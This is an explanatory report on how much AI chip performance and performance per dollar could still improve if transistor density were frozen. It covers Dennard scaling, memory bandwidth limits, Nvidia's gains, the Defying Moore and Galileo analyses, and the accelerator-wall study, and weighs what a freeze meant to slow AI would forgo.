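# How much AI hardware could still improve if transistors stopped shrinking: packaging, chiplets, optics, in-memory computing and the scope of a freeze

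## What would a freeze on transistor size stop, and what would it leave free?

A node freeze is a hypothetical rule that would bar companies from making chips on a manufacturing process denser than the best one in use when the rule begins. The idea appeals to people who want to slow artificial intelligence by keeping computing power scarce. AI systems do enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, and for decades chips improved largely because engineers kept shrinking the transistor, the tiny switch that makes up every digital circuit. But a chip's usefulness for AI also depends on its layout, the memory beside it, its links to other chips and its price, none of which a freeze would restrict. Whether a freeze would keep computing power scarce depends on how much AI hardware could still improve through these alone.

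### Transistors, wafers, dies and nodes

A transistor passes or blocks current depending on the voltage at its control terminal, the gate. A small group of transistors, also called a gate, performs an elementary logical step, such as giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. Several thousand transistors can multiply two numbers. Chipmakers build transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by projecting patterns of light onto it layer after layer, a process called lithography. They then cut the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A lithography machine can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, and no ordinary die can be larger than this area, known as the reticle limit.

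A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), and a smaller number means a denser process. The number once described a length on the chip. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a survey of new technologies for policymakers, it has not done so for at least a decade and is now a label for improved circuit density, which makers achieve by building upwards and adopting new materials. Popular accounts still explain it as the width of the transistor's gate, as Nikkei Asia's *The great nanometer chip race* did in 2023. A ban on "anything below 2 nm" would therefore restrict only the name, so a workable freeze would have to cap the number of transistors per square millimetre.

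### Why smaller used to mean faster, cooler and cheaper

Until the early 2000s a smaller transistor was better in nearly every respect, for a reason that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out in 1974. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic. Shrink every dimension of a logic gate, and its voltages too, by a factor κ, typically 1.4 from one generation to the next. The gate then takes up 1/κ² of its old area, so about twice as many fit on a chip of roughly the same size and cost. It switches in 1/κ of the time. The energy it loses at each switch is proportional to its electrical capacitance times the square of the supply voltage. Capacitance falls to 1/κ because the wires are shorter, and the squared voltage falls to 1/κ², so the energy falls to 1/κ³, a little over a third. Multiply the number of gates per unit of area, the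 capacitance, the clock rate and the squared voltage, and the power per unit of area comes out as

κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1.

A chip could thus hold twice the gates and run 1.4 times faster without getting any hotter or costing more.

Voltage was the weak point. As designers lower the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, the current that leaks through it when it is off grows exponentially. The scale of this leakage depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained that the threshold had reached its practical floor, and that with a fixed threshold, lowering the supply voltage saves energy only by making the chip slower. From the 130 nm node onwards, the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all. At a constant voltage, the formula above gives a power per unit of area that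 grows by κ², doubling with each generation, if the clock keeps speeding up. Chips could not absorb that increase because their power density had already risen thirtyfold. Voltages had fallen more slowly than Dennard's rule required, while designers had raised clock rates faster than it allowed (Horowitz, 2014). Dennard himself reworked his theory for transistors that keep shrinking at a constant supply voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006).

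The damage is clearest in energy. A speaker quoted by insideHPC, a supercomputing news site, put the gain in performance per watt at 2.8-fold per generation under Dennard scaling and about 1.3-fold since. (The 2.8 is Dennard's κ³ when κ is the square root of two.) Cost improvements seem to have faded too. Ondrej Burkacky, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Nikkei Asia that the fall in cost per transistor had basically ended at 28 nm, a node many generations behind today's best, though his remark is not a measured series. A newer node still packs in more transistors, but it no longer automatically brings higher speed, energy savings and lower cost, so a freeze would take away less than it once would have.

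### What happens inside an AI chip

A neural network works by multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Some hold the model's weights, the values learned in training, and others represent the text or image being processed. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, a model's running time is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast data can move, and how much data the memory can hold.

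The data sits mostly outside the die, in memory chips, so the arithmetic units are often idle until it arrives. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses a standard formula called the roofline model, in which a chip's rate is at most the smaller of its peak rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs on each byte it fetches. If a chip can do 500 trillion operations a second and its memory delivers 5 trillion bytes a second, a task needs at least 100 operations per byte to use the whole chip. A task with 10 operations per byte runs at no more than 50 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the peak rate. The textbook gives the same order of loss for a chip with that peak rate that is "bogged down moving parameters around in memory".

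How much memory bandwidth limits a chip depends on the work. In training and in prefill, when the model reads a user's prompt, the chip processes many tokens (words or pieces of words) together and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic speed is often the limit. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must stream the weights from memory again for each one. Ma and Patterson of Google, in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), call this phase inherently memory-bound. Users served together can share each fetch of the weights, but each conversation also has its own growing store of intermediate results, which the chip must reread at every step. Patel and Singh conclude that this part of the work stays short of bandwidth however many users share the chip. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory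 bandwidth, known as the memory wall, has also widened. By Ma and Patterson's count, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

The remaining delay comes from communication between chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so hundreds or thousands of chips divide the work and exchange partial results. Once the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, adding more chips helps little. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated that a three-month training run could not use its hardware efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. It put this limit lower for Nvidia's H100 chip than for its predecessor, the A100, because the H100's memory and links had not improved as much as its arithmetic speed.

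### Performance per dollar and its parts

Performance per dollar is the useful AI work that a unit of money buys, counting both the purchase and the running of the hardware. In a simple form:

performance per dollar = (peak rate × share of the peak used × time in service) ÷ (purchase price + electricity).

A longer life spreads the purchase price over more work but adds to the electricity bill. Many comparisons use peak operations per dollar of purchase price because it takes only a specification sheet and a price to calculate. That measure leaves out everything in the previous few paragraphs. Ma and Patterson stress that a high peak rate on a giant die need not mean high performance when generating text, and they want designers to judge hardware by realistic performance against the total cost of owning it, including power.

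Engineers who train models measure the share of the peak rate they achieve as model FLOPs utilisation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part). They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then divide by the peak rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about six operations per model parameter per token: two for a multiplication and an addition, times three because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. As a rule of thumb, it suggests aiming for more than 40%. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on H100 chips. Recent reports give lower figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives 21% in steady running on Nvidia's B300, and 18% when the slow periods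 after restarts are included.

These figures do not show a trend, because the models and counting methods differ. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in which the share rose from 26% to 33% only because the engineers began to count work that the chips repeated to save memory. Still, every figure shows that most of the chips' peak performance goes unused. Doubling Beam's 21% would double performance per dollar with the same silicon at the same price. Even perfect use would bring a little under a fivefold gain from 21%.

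Electricity costs also limit how far performance per dollar can improve. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt continuously for five years, with power at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The electricity comes to about $3,500, so halving the chip's consumption would raise performance per dollar by only 5 or 6%. If the chip's price fell to $3,000, however, electricity would be the larger cost, and further price cuts would achieve less and less. Further gains would then depend increasingly on reducing the energy used per operation, which is what shrinking transistors once improved fastest.

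### Why anyone would want a freeze

Suppose a dangerous AI system takes a fixed amount of computation to build. Its hardware cost is that amount divided by performance per dollar. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, the cost falls to 1/32 in ten years, and a project that only a few giant firms could afford comes within reach of many more. Better hardware also weakens limits on computing power. A cap on how many chips a company may own allows more computation each time chips improve. A cap on the computation in any one training run does not loosen by itself, but it gets harder to police as the hardware needed to break it becomes smaller and cheaper. A hardware freeze aims to stop the cost from falling, though better algorithms could still lower it by reducing the computation needed.

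The writer Gwern made an early version of the case for slowing chip progress in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that mostly dates from around 2012. (Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Gwern was worried about brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software, which by the estimates in the essay would take somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ operations a second. Gwern argued that emulation depends more on raw hardware than an AI written from scratch does, so slower hardware would make it more likely that the from-scratch AI came first. People who now want to slow AI would also do it by slowing hardware, but their aim is nearly the reverse.

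Gwern spent most of the essay arguing that chip progress could be deliberately slowed. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. A fab cost billions of dollars, more with each generation, and small or secret plants could not compete because producers learn by volume. The industry was also vulnerable to shocks. In December 2010 a dip in the power supply of less than a tenth of a second at one Toshiba plant cut its output for the quarter by 20% and world flash-memory production by 7.5%. After floods in Thailand in 2011, hard-drive prices lost about two years of progress and did not catch up, though the hard-drive industry was also merging into three firms at the time, so the floods may not explain the whole loss. Gwern declined to argue that a slowdown would be desirable, noted that slower economic growth also kills people, and thought China was unlikely to take part.

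Gwern wrote that if all research ended, makers could still lower prices somewhat by making existing production more efficient, but "these price drops would quickly hit an asymptote". The essay does not estimate where that limit lies or how many years of gains would remain before reaching it. It also assumes that all research stops, whereas a node freeze would stop one line of research and let the others continue.

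### The thought experiment

The freeze caps transistor density at that of the densest process in commercial use. Everything else can still change, including chip design, memory, packaging (the methods of joining several dies so closely that they work almost as one chip), the links between chips, prices, and the number of chips made. The freeze rules out stacking transistors within a single die, which chipmakers are developing, because this raises density. Stacking finished dies is still allowed because it counts as packaging.

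Even if transistor size were frozen, any AI chip made on a less dense process could still move to the densest one available. Apple was selling a phone with a 3 nm chip in 2023, while Amazon's first 3 nm AI chip, Trainium3, began shipping only in December 2025, according to Patel and Singh.

No published proposal seems to freeze only transistor size. Gwern's covers fabs and research in general, and the treaty and moratorium drafts that mention chips also go beyond transistor size. A freeze on size alone is worth studying because so few firms work at the densest nodes that density is an obvious thing to police. If such a freeze would not keep computing power scarce, a serious proposal has to cover more of the industry, which means monitoring more firms.

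Chipmakers have been preparing for slower shrinking for a long time. In 2009 Chiang Shang-yi, then head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, persuaded its founder to put $100 million and 400 people into packaging, on the grounds that Moore's law might be running out; for two years, he told Nikkei Asia, no customer would pay for the result. Packaging of that kind now joins the memory to the processor in Nvidia's AI chips. It is one of six routes that a node freeze would leave open:

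- Designers can rearrange the same number of transistors to suit neural networks better, for instance by computing with shorter numbers.
- High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor, can deliver data faster and so cut the time that arithmetic units stand idle.
- Chiplets, smaller dies that engineers combine in one package side by side or on top of each other, can put more silicon to work together than the reticle limit allows on one die.
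- Optical links can carry data between chips as light, with more bandwidth and less energy than copper wires.
- In-memory computing does arithmetic inside or right beside the memory, and analogue computing represents numbers by physical quantities such as current, both in order to move less data or spend less energy on each operation.
- Prices can fall with no technical progress at all, if margins shrink, factories pay off their equipment, or makers produce more chips and get better at it.

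## How much of AI chips' progress came from smaller transistors?

The best-known answer comes from Nvidia. In August 2023 the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), said that Nvidia's best single chip for inference (running a trained model) had become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. The K20X of 2012 did 3.94 trillion operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 did 4,000 trillion. He split the gain into four factors:

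16 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (more complex instructions) × 2.5 (process, 28 nm to 5 nm) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

On this account smaller transistors contributed 2.5-fold, and changes in design contributed the other 400-fold.

### Where the factors come from

To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers in two halvings, which gives the factor of 16. Shorter numbers also need smaller circuits. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, a multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres for 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1,640 for 16-bit ones and 282 for 8-bit whole numbers.

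Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so the total per multiplication and addition falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2. This 14-fold saving is close to Dally's figure of 12.5. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions tensor cores.

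Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's hardware can do this only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Engineers therefore have to prune a model to fit this pattern before sparsity can speed it up.

In November 2024 Dally extended the series to the B200, which does 20,000 trillion operations a second. The slides of *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) put the gain over twelve years at 5,000-fold, with factors of 32 for number formats, 12.5 for instructions, 3 for process, 2 for sparsity and, newly added, 2 for die size. These multiply to 4,800. He gave the same breakdown in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), where he said he had measured the contribution of process by performance per watt. The spacing of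 the chip's metal wires shrank by a factor of a little less than three between 28 nm and 4 nm, not the seven that the names suggest. He said "we kind of cheated a little bit" on die size, because what Nvidia calls one B200 is two dies, each as large as the reticle limit allows.

### What the thousandfold counts

Dally's chart labels every rate as 8-bit operations, but several of the older chips did not do 8-bit arithmetic at the speeds shown. Comparing his rates with Epoch AI's hardware list shows which number format each rate refers to.

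| Chip | Year | Process | Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | Format counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.94 | 32-bit |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 6.84 | 32-bit |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 16-bit |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | 16-bit |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 8-bit |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 8-bit, with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 8-bit, with sparsity |
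| B200 (two dies) | 2024 | 4 nm | 20,000 | 4-bit, with sparsity |

These peak rates come from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and they don't all count the same kind of operation. Epoch lists 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations a second for the K20X and 67 trillion for the H100, a 17-fold gain. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022), which compared chips from many makers, found that the peak rate within any one number format rose at most about 30-fold in ten years. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that mixing formats, as Nvidia's figures do, nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The faster trend is popularly called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, and Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's blog, uses the name for Dally's thousandfold gain.

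The factor of 2.5 for process may understate how much smaller transistors contributed. Nvidia's specifications give the K20X 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 80 billion, 11 times as many. The die also grew, from about 560 to 814 square millimetres, so each square millimetre holds nearly eight times as many transistors. Dally's figure is much lower because he counts only the increase in arithmetic per watt. That would be the right measure if heat were the only limit on a chip, but Nvidia has also let its chips draw more power. His 2024 slides show a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency and a 5,000-fold gain in speed, so the power per chip must have risen about fourfold. The extra transistors let Nvidia put that power to use, and part of the gain Dally credits to new instructions needed the space that smaller transistors freed.

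Still, shorter numbers also free up chip area without smaller transistors, since about 27 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. The node's share is somewhere between 1.3 and about four of the ten doublings that make up a thousandfold gain. The lower figure comes from Dally's factor of 2.5, and the upper one credits the node with the whole 17-fold gain in 32-bit arithmetic.

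Comparing chips made on the same node shows how much design contributed on its own. The P100, V100 and RTX 8000 all used 16 nm, and the rate in Dally's chart rose 12-fold from the first to the last in about two years. Introducing tensor cores multiplied the rate by nearly six and switching to 8-bit numbers doubled it, and both were one-time gains. From the H100 to the B200 the rate rose fivefold, but the second die accounted for a factor of two and 4-bit numbers for another two, so each die was only about 25% faster in 8-bit arithmetic.

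### Yearly rates

Dally's chart covers one company's best chips, each measured in the newest number format of its time. Yearly rates of improvement in performance at a fixed format, or in performance per dollar or per watt, are easier to compare with the gains a freeze would take away.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Over ten years | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (Epoch AI) | 36% | 22-fold | AI chips from many makers; gains from tensor cores come on top |
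| Peak 16-bit operations per second (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 62% | about 130-fold | Nvidia data-centre chips, tensor cores included, sparsity left out |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt (Epoch AI) | 40% | 29-fold | The most efficient chips, tensor cores included |
| Performance per dollar, older series (Epoch AI) | about 30% | 14-fold | Leading chips, each priced at an eighth of an eight-chip server |
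| Performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 54-fold, if it lasted | All the main AI chips sold, at purchase price |

The first two rows differ mainly in how they treat tensor cores. Epoch plots them as a separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues count them with everything else because they do the work buyers pay for. The higher growth rate therefore includes the jump in 2017, when the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip rose sixfold without a new node. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or about eightfold in a decade, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* put the doubling time at four years. Work limited by memory has therefore sped up far less than a thousandfold.

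The efficiency figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. If Dally is right about performance per watt, smaller transistors account for a factor of 2.5 to 3 in such a gain, and design accounts for the remaining factor of about ten.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) agrees well with an earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. That study compared chips using 32-bit numbers and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 33% a year. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year, the headline rate on its *Trends in AI* page, measures something else. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the format, added up the results for all chips sold in a quarter, and divided by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. A chip therefore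 gains nothing by halving the bits per number and doubling its speed, but the format can still differ between chips. Nvidia's GB300 scores about a third better per dollar than its GB200, though Epoch AI lists the same 16-bit rate for both, so the improvement seems to come from faster 4-bit arithmetic.

The 49% estimate also rests on only twelve quarters of data and has a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. By late 2025 the GB200 offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of the H100. Since the process had moved only from 5 nm to 4 nm, most of that gain must have come from the second die, design changes and Nvidia's pricing.

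### A model of the technology gap

None of these trends isolates the effect of smaller transistors, because Nvidia changed the design with every generation. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses a model to estimate how much faster the same chip design would run AI work on a denser node. (The article also simulates a specialised 12 nm chip that roughly matches Nvidia's 5 nm one.) The model starts from estimates of how transistors change between nodes, with 12 nm set to 1.

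| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

From 12 nm to 3 nm, a transistor shrinks to a seventh of its area and switches a little over twice as fast, but its cost only halves. Nearly all the savings in cost and power come before 5 nm. McKinsey's Ondrej Burkacky, quoted earlier, was more pessimistic, saying that cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, but for the newest nodes his view nearly matches these figures.

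The table's 3 nm column is a projection made years before 3 nm chips went on sale. The table draws on a 2017 set of scaling equations, whose title covers 180 nm to 7 nm, and a 2019 press article. Its rows are also inconsistent, since multiplying the 3 nm wafer price by the area gives a cost per transistor of 0.37, not the 0.50 in the table.

To turn these numbers into speed, the article divides the running time of an AI program into three parts. Some operations wait on memory bandwidth, some are limited by arithmetic, and some are limited by latency, the delay in fetching scattered pieces of data. If r_bw, r_c and r_l are the shares of time that each takes on the older chip, and s_bw, s_c and s_l are the factors by which the newer chip speeds each one up, then

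speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l).

The calculation uses Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that does not get faster limits the whole. The article sets the gain in memory bandwidth, s_bw, to 1 because a chipmaker can attach the same memory to a chip on either node. For the gain in arithmetic speed, s_c, it multiplies the gain in density, 6.7, by the gain in switching speed, 2.165, to get 14.5. Latency improves more slowly than density, and the article estimates its gain, s_l, by raising 6.7 to a power between 0.25 and 1. A power of 0.5 gives an s_l of about 2.6.

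For large language models the article uses r_c = 0.64 and r_l = 0.10, which leaves r_bw = 0.26. Then

speedup = 1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038) ≈ 2.9.

Increasing arithmetic speed more than 14-fold makes the program 2.9 times faster. With unlimited arithmetic speed and no latency, chips would still spend 26% of the original time waiting for memory, limiting the speedup to 1/0.26, or 3.8. The article contrasts the 2.9-fold speedup with the eightfold gain traditionally expected from three node generations. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the same method gives a 1.45-fold speedup for language models and a 1.3-fold speedup for MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks.

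### How far to trust the model

The article tests its formula on Nvidia's V100 and A100. It predicts the A100's speedup over the V100 from the shares of running time measured on the V100 and the ratios of the two chips' peak speed and bandwidth, then compares this with the measured speedup. For BERT, an early language model, the predicted speedup was 2.3-fold and the measured one 2.1-fold. For an image-segmentation model, both were 2.1-fold. The worst case was a recommendation model, with a prediction of 1.8-fold and a measurement of 1.2-fold. The formula matched or overestimated the measured speedup in every case, so it is a reasonable guide but, if anything, an optimistic one. However, the test used the two chips' real specifications, so it did not check the step from node to specification, on which the 14.5 figure depends.

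The article seems to use the wrong value for one input. The shares of running time should come from the older chip, but it took its 0.64 from a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100. Its V100 measurements for BERT are 72% arithmetic, 25% bandwidth and 3% latency, and with these the formula gives a 3.2-fold gain from 12 nm to 3 nm. For a speech-recognition model, with 80% arithmetic and 15% bandwidth, the gain is about 4.5-fold. So 2.9 is typical of the programs tested, but some can gain more. The uncertainty about s_c matters much less, since halving s_c to about 7 lowers the 2.9 only to 2.6.

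The choice of benchmarks biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Most of them are older models, while much of today's demand is for generating text, which is limited far more by memory speed. If memory took 60% of the running time, a newer process node could make the work at most 1.7 times as fast.

The assumption that matters most for a freeze is that memory bandwidth stays fixed. Memory has kept improving, and when all chips get faster memory, arithmetic takes up a larger share of the running time, so denser transistors help more. If both the 12 nm and the 3 nm chip got memory twice as fast, the older chip's running time would fall from 1 to 0.87 and the newer chip's from 0.34 to 0.21, widening the gap from 2.9-fold to 4.1-fold. With memory four times as fast, the gap would reach 5.5-fold. A freeze would therefore sacrifice more performance if stacked memory advances quickly, though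 chips would also be faster in that case.

### What a freeze forgoes in a decade

Peak rates suggest that much of the progress would be lost without smaller transistors. Between the V100 and the H100, which both have tensor cores, the 16-bit rate in Epoch's list rose 8.3-fold in about five years. The density and speed figures in the *Defying Moore* table would predict an 8.9-fold rise from 12 nm to 5 nm. So once tensor cores were in place, Nvidia's peak rate at a fixed number format grew about as fast as shrinking alone would allow. Without denser nodes, most of that growth would have had to come from bigger packages or further design changes.

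The loss looks smaller when measured by delivered performance, because faster arithmetic units spend more of their time waiting for memory. Dally's estimate is 2.5-fold in performance per watt over ten years. The move from the V100 to the first 3 nm parts of late 2025 took AI chips about eight and a half years, and 2.9-fold over that time is about 3.5-fold a decade. The move from 7 nm, which the A100 used in 2020, to 3 nm took five and a half years, and 1.45-fold over that time is a little under twofold a decade. These three figures measure different things, but together they suggest a loss of roughly two- to three-and-a-half-fold per decade for a die of a given size, and more if memory speeds up.

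The loss is smaller still in performance per dollar. A 3 nm wafer costs 1.55 times as much as a 7 nm one in the article's table, so a die of the same size that runs 1.45 times as fast delivers slightly less performance per dollar of silicon. Buyers still gain because they also pay for memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin. If the processor's silicon made up a tenth of a chip's price, the price would rise by 5 or 6% and performance per dollar by about 37%.

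Even if we ignore rising wafer prices, a loss of two- to three-and-a-half-fold per decade is 7 to 13% a year. Performance per dollar has grown about 30% a year over the long run, so with that loss it would grow 15 to 21% a year, provided that everything else kept improving as fast as before. That is doubtful, because Dally's largest factor came from cutting numbers from 32 bits to 4, and their length can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such gains could continue.

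## How much more can chip design get out of the same transistors?

Number formats cannot shrink much further, so under a freeze designers would have to look for savings elsewhere on the chip. They would find some, because processors spend most of their energy on work other than arithmetic.

### Where the energy goes

A general-purpose processor has to fetch and decode each instruction, load the numbers into registers (tiny, fast stores beside the arithmetic units) and store the result. In an embedded processor, the simple kind inside household appliances, supplying instructions takes 42% of the energy, supplying data 28%, the clock and control circuits 24%, and arithmetic 6%, according to MIT lecture slides (2023). If a designer could remove everything but the arithmetic, the same work would take about a seventeenth of the energy.

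A domain-specific accelerator is a chip designed for one class of work, such as multiplying matrices. Its designers build the sequence of steps into the wiring, so it needs few instructions. Numbers pass straight from one arithmetic unit to the next or are stored in small memories nearby, and the designers leave out circuits the work never uses. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, an early accelerator for neural networks, raised performance per watt roughly 50-fold in the company's data centres, according to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*.

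Nvidia's graphics chips, or GPUs, have since achieved much of this saving. Overhead accounts for only about a fifth of the energy used by the V100's matrix instruction. But a GPU still has large register files, and some of its circuits do 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks hardly need. It also moves a lot of data to and from main memory.

### A 12 nm design against Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips

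The second experiment in *Defying Moore* tested whether a better layout could make up for an older node. The team designed Galileo, a grid of tiles that each hold a simple processor core, a unit that does many multiplications at once, and a slice of the chip's memory. Two features reduce data movement. A small circuit in each tile rearranges numbers into the order that matrix multiplication needs, whereas a GPU does this by shuffling them through its registers. Another small core sends data to the tiles that will use it without waiting for requests, and one copy crossing the chip can serve many tiles. Galileo also runs well on smaller batches of inputs than GPUs, which need large batches to keep their units busy and so generate more memory traffic.

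The team simulated two 12 nm versions. They sized the G7 to match the peak rate of Nvidia's A100 and the G5 to come as close as possible to the H100.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit rate (trillion operations a second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
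| Memory beside the chip (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Average energy per operation (picojoules) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Averaged over the MLPerf benchmarks, the G7 ran trained models 2.5 times as fast as the A100 and trained them 2.2 times as fast, with 7 and 6 times the energy efficiency. The two chips had almost the same peak rate, so the speedup came from keeping more of the G7's arithmetic units busy. The G5 beat the H100 by less, 1.4-fold on inference and 1.1-fold on training, with 3.8 and 3.0 times the energy efficiency. The older node did limit the G5, which reached only 78% of the H100's peak rate because a 12 nm die that matched it would have exceeded the reticle limit.

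The G5 also did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the language model in the set. The H100 automatically converts part of that work to 8-bit numbers, and in Nvidia's published results it trained BERT 6.7 times as fast as the A100 baseline. The team pointed out that the G5 could use the same conversion, which doesn't depend on transistor size.

Under the article's technology-gap formula, a 7 nm chip runs a typical MLPerf program 1.6 times as fast as the same design at 12 nm, and a 5 nm chip runs it 2.0 times as fast. Galileo, at 12 nm, still beat the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 on inference. By this rough calculation, its design would be about four times as fast as the A100's and 2.8 times as fast as the H100's on the same node. Galileo's advantage is smaller over the newer H100, probably because Nvidia was already making the same improvements.

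Nobody built Galileo, however. The team recorded the sequence of operations in real programs, fed it to a performance model, and estimated area and power from published data on components. They compared the results with measured or published speeds of finished Nvidia chips, which favors the simulated chip because real hardware loses time in ways that models leave out. The energy figures seem less reliable than the speed figures. The G5 and the H100 have the same rated power, so a 1.4-fold speedup gives 3.8 times the efficiency only if the G5 actually draws little more than a third of the H100's power.

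The simulation also assumes good software for a new kind of chip, which the team calls a significant hurdle. Five of the six benchmark programs recognise images or speech or make recommendations, and the sixth, BERT, is small by today's standards. Each test ran on a single machine. The G5's smaller memory would be a disadvantage for large language models, since the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, which requires five G5s or two H100s.

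### The accelerator wall

In 2019 two computer architects at Princeton reached a gloomier view of specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how far specialised chips had improved beyond what their better transistors would explain. They collected the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics chips and fitted a model that predicts a chip's potential from its node, die area, clock rate and power limit. Then they divided:

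specialisation return = reported gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone.

If a new chip is twice as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone should make it twice as fast, the return is 1, meaning the new design is no better than the old one.

| Chips | Reported gain in speed | Specialisation return | Further speedup projected for 5 nm | Further gain in energy efficiency projected for 5 nm |
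|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 510-fold per mm² | 1.7 | 2 to 20-fold | 1.4 to 5-fold |
| Graphics chips running games | 13 to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 1.7-fold |
| Video decoders | 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest | 3 to 130-fold | 1.2 to 14-fold |
| Neural networks on reconfigurable chips | 9 to 24-fold | up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4-fold | 2.7 to 3.5-fold |

Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation, shows the pattern most clearly. The best mining chips are about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary processor. The move to the first dedicated chips brought about a thousandfold of that. Dedicated chips then improved another 510 to 600-fold, but better transistors account for about 300-fold, and one algorithmic trick added a one-time 20%. Graphics chips did little better, since a 16 nm generation used its transistors about as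 well as a 65 nm one. The neural-network row covers only four years and only reconfigurable chips, whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, and the return had already stopped rising for the fastest of these.

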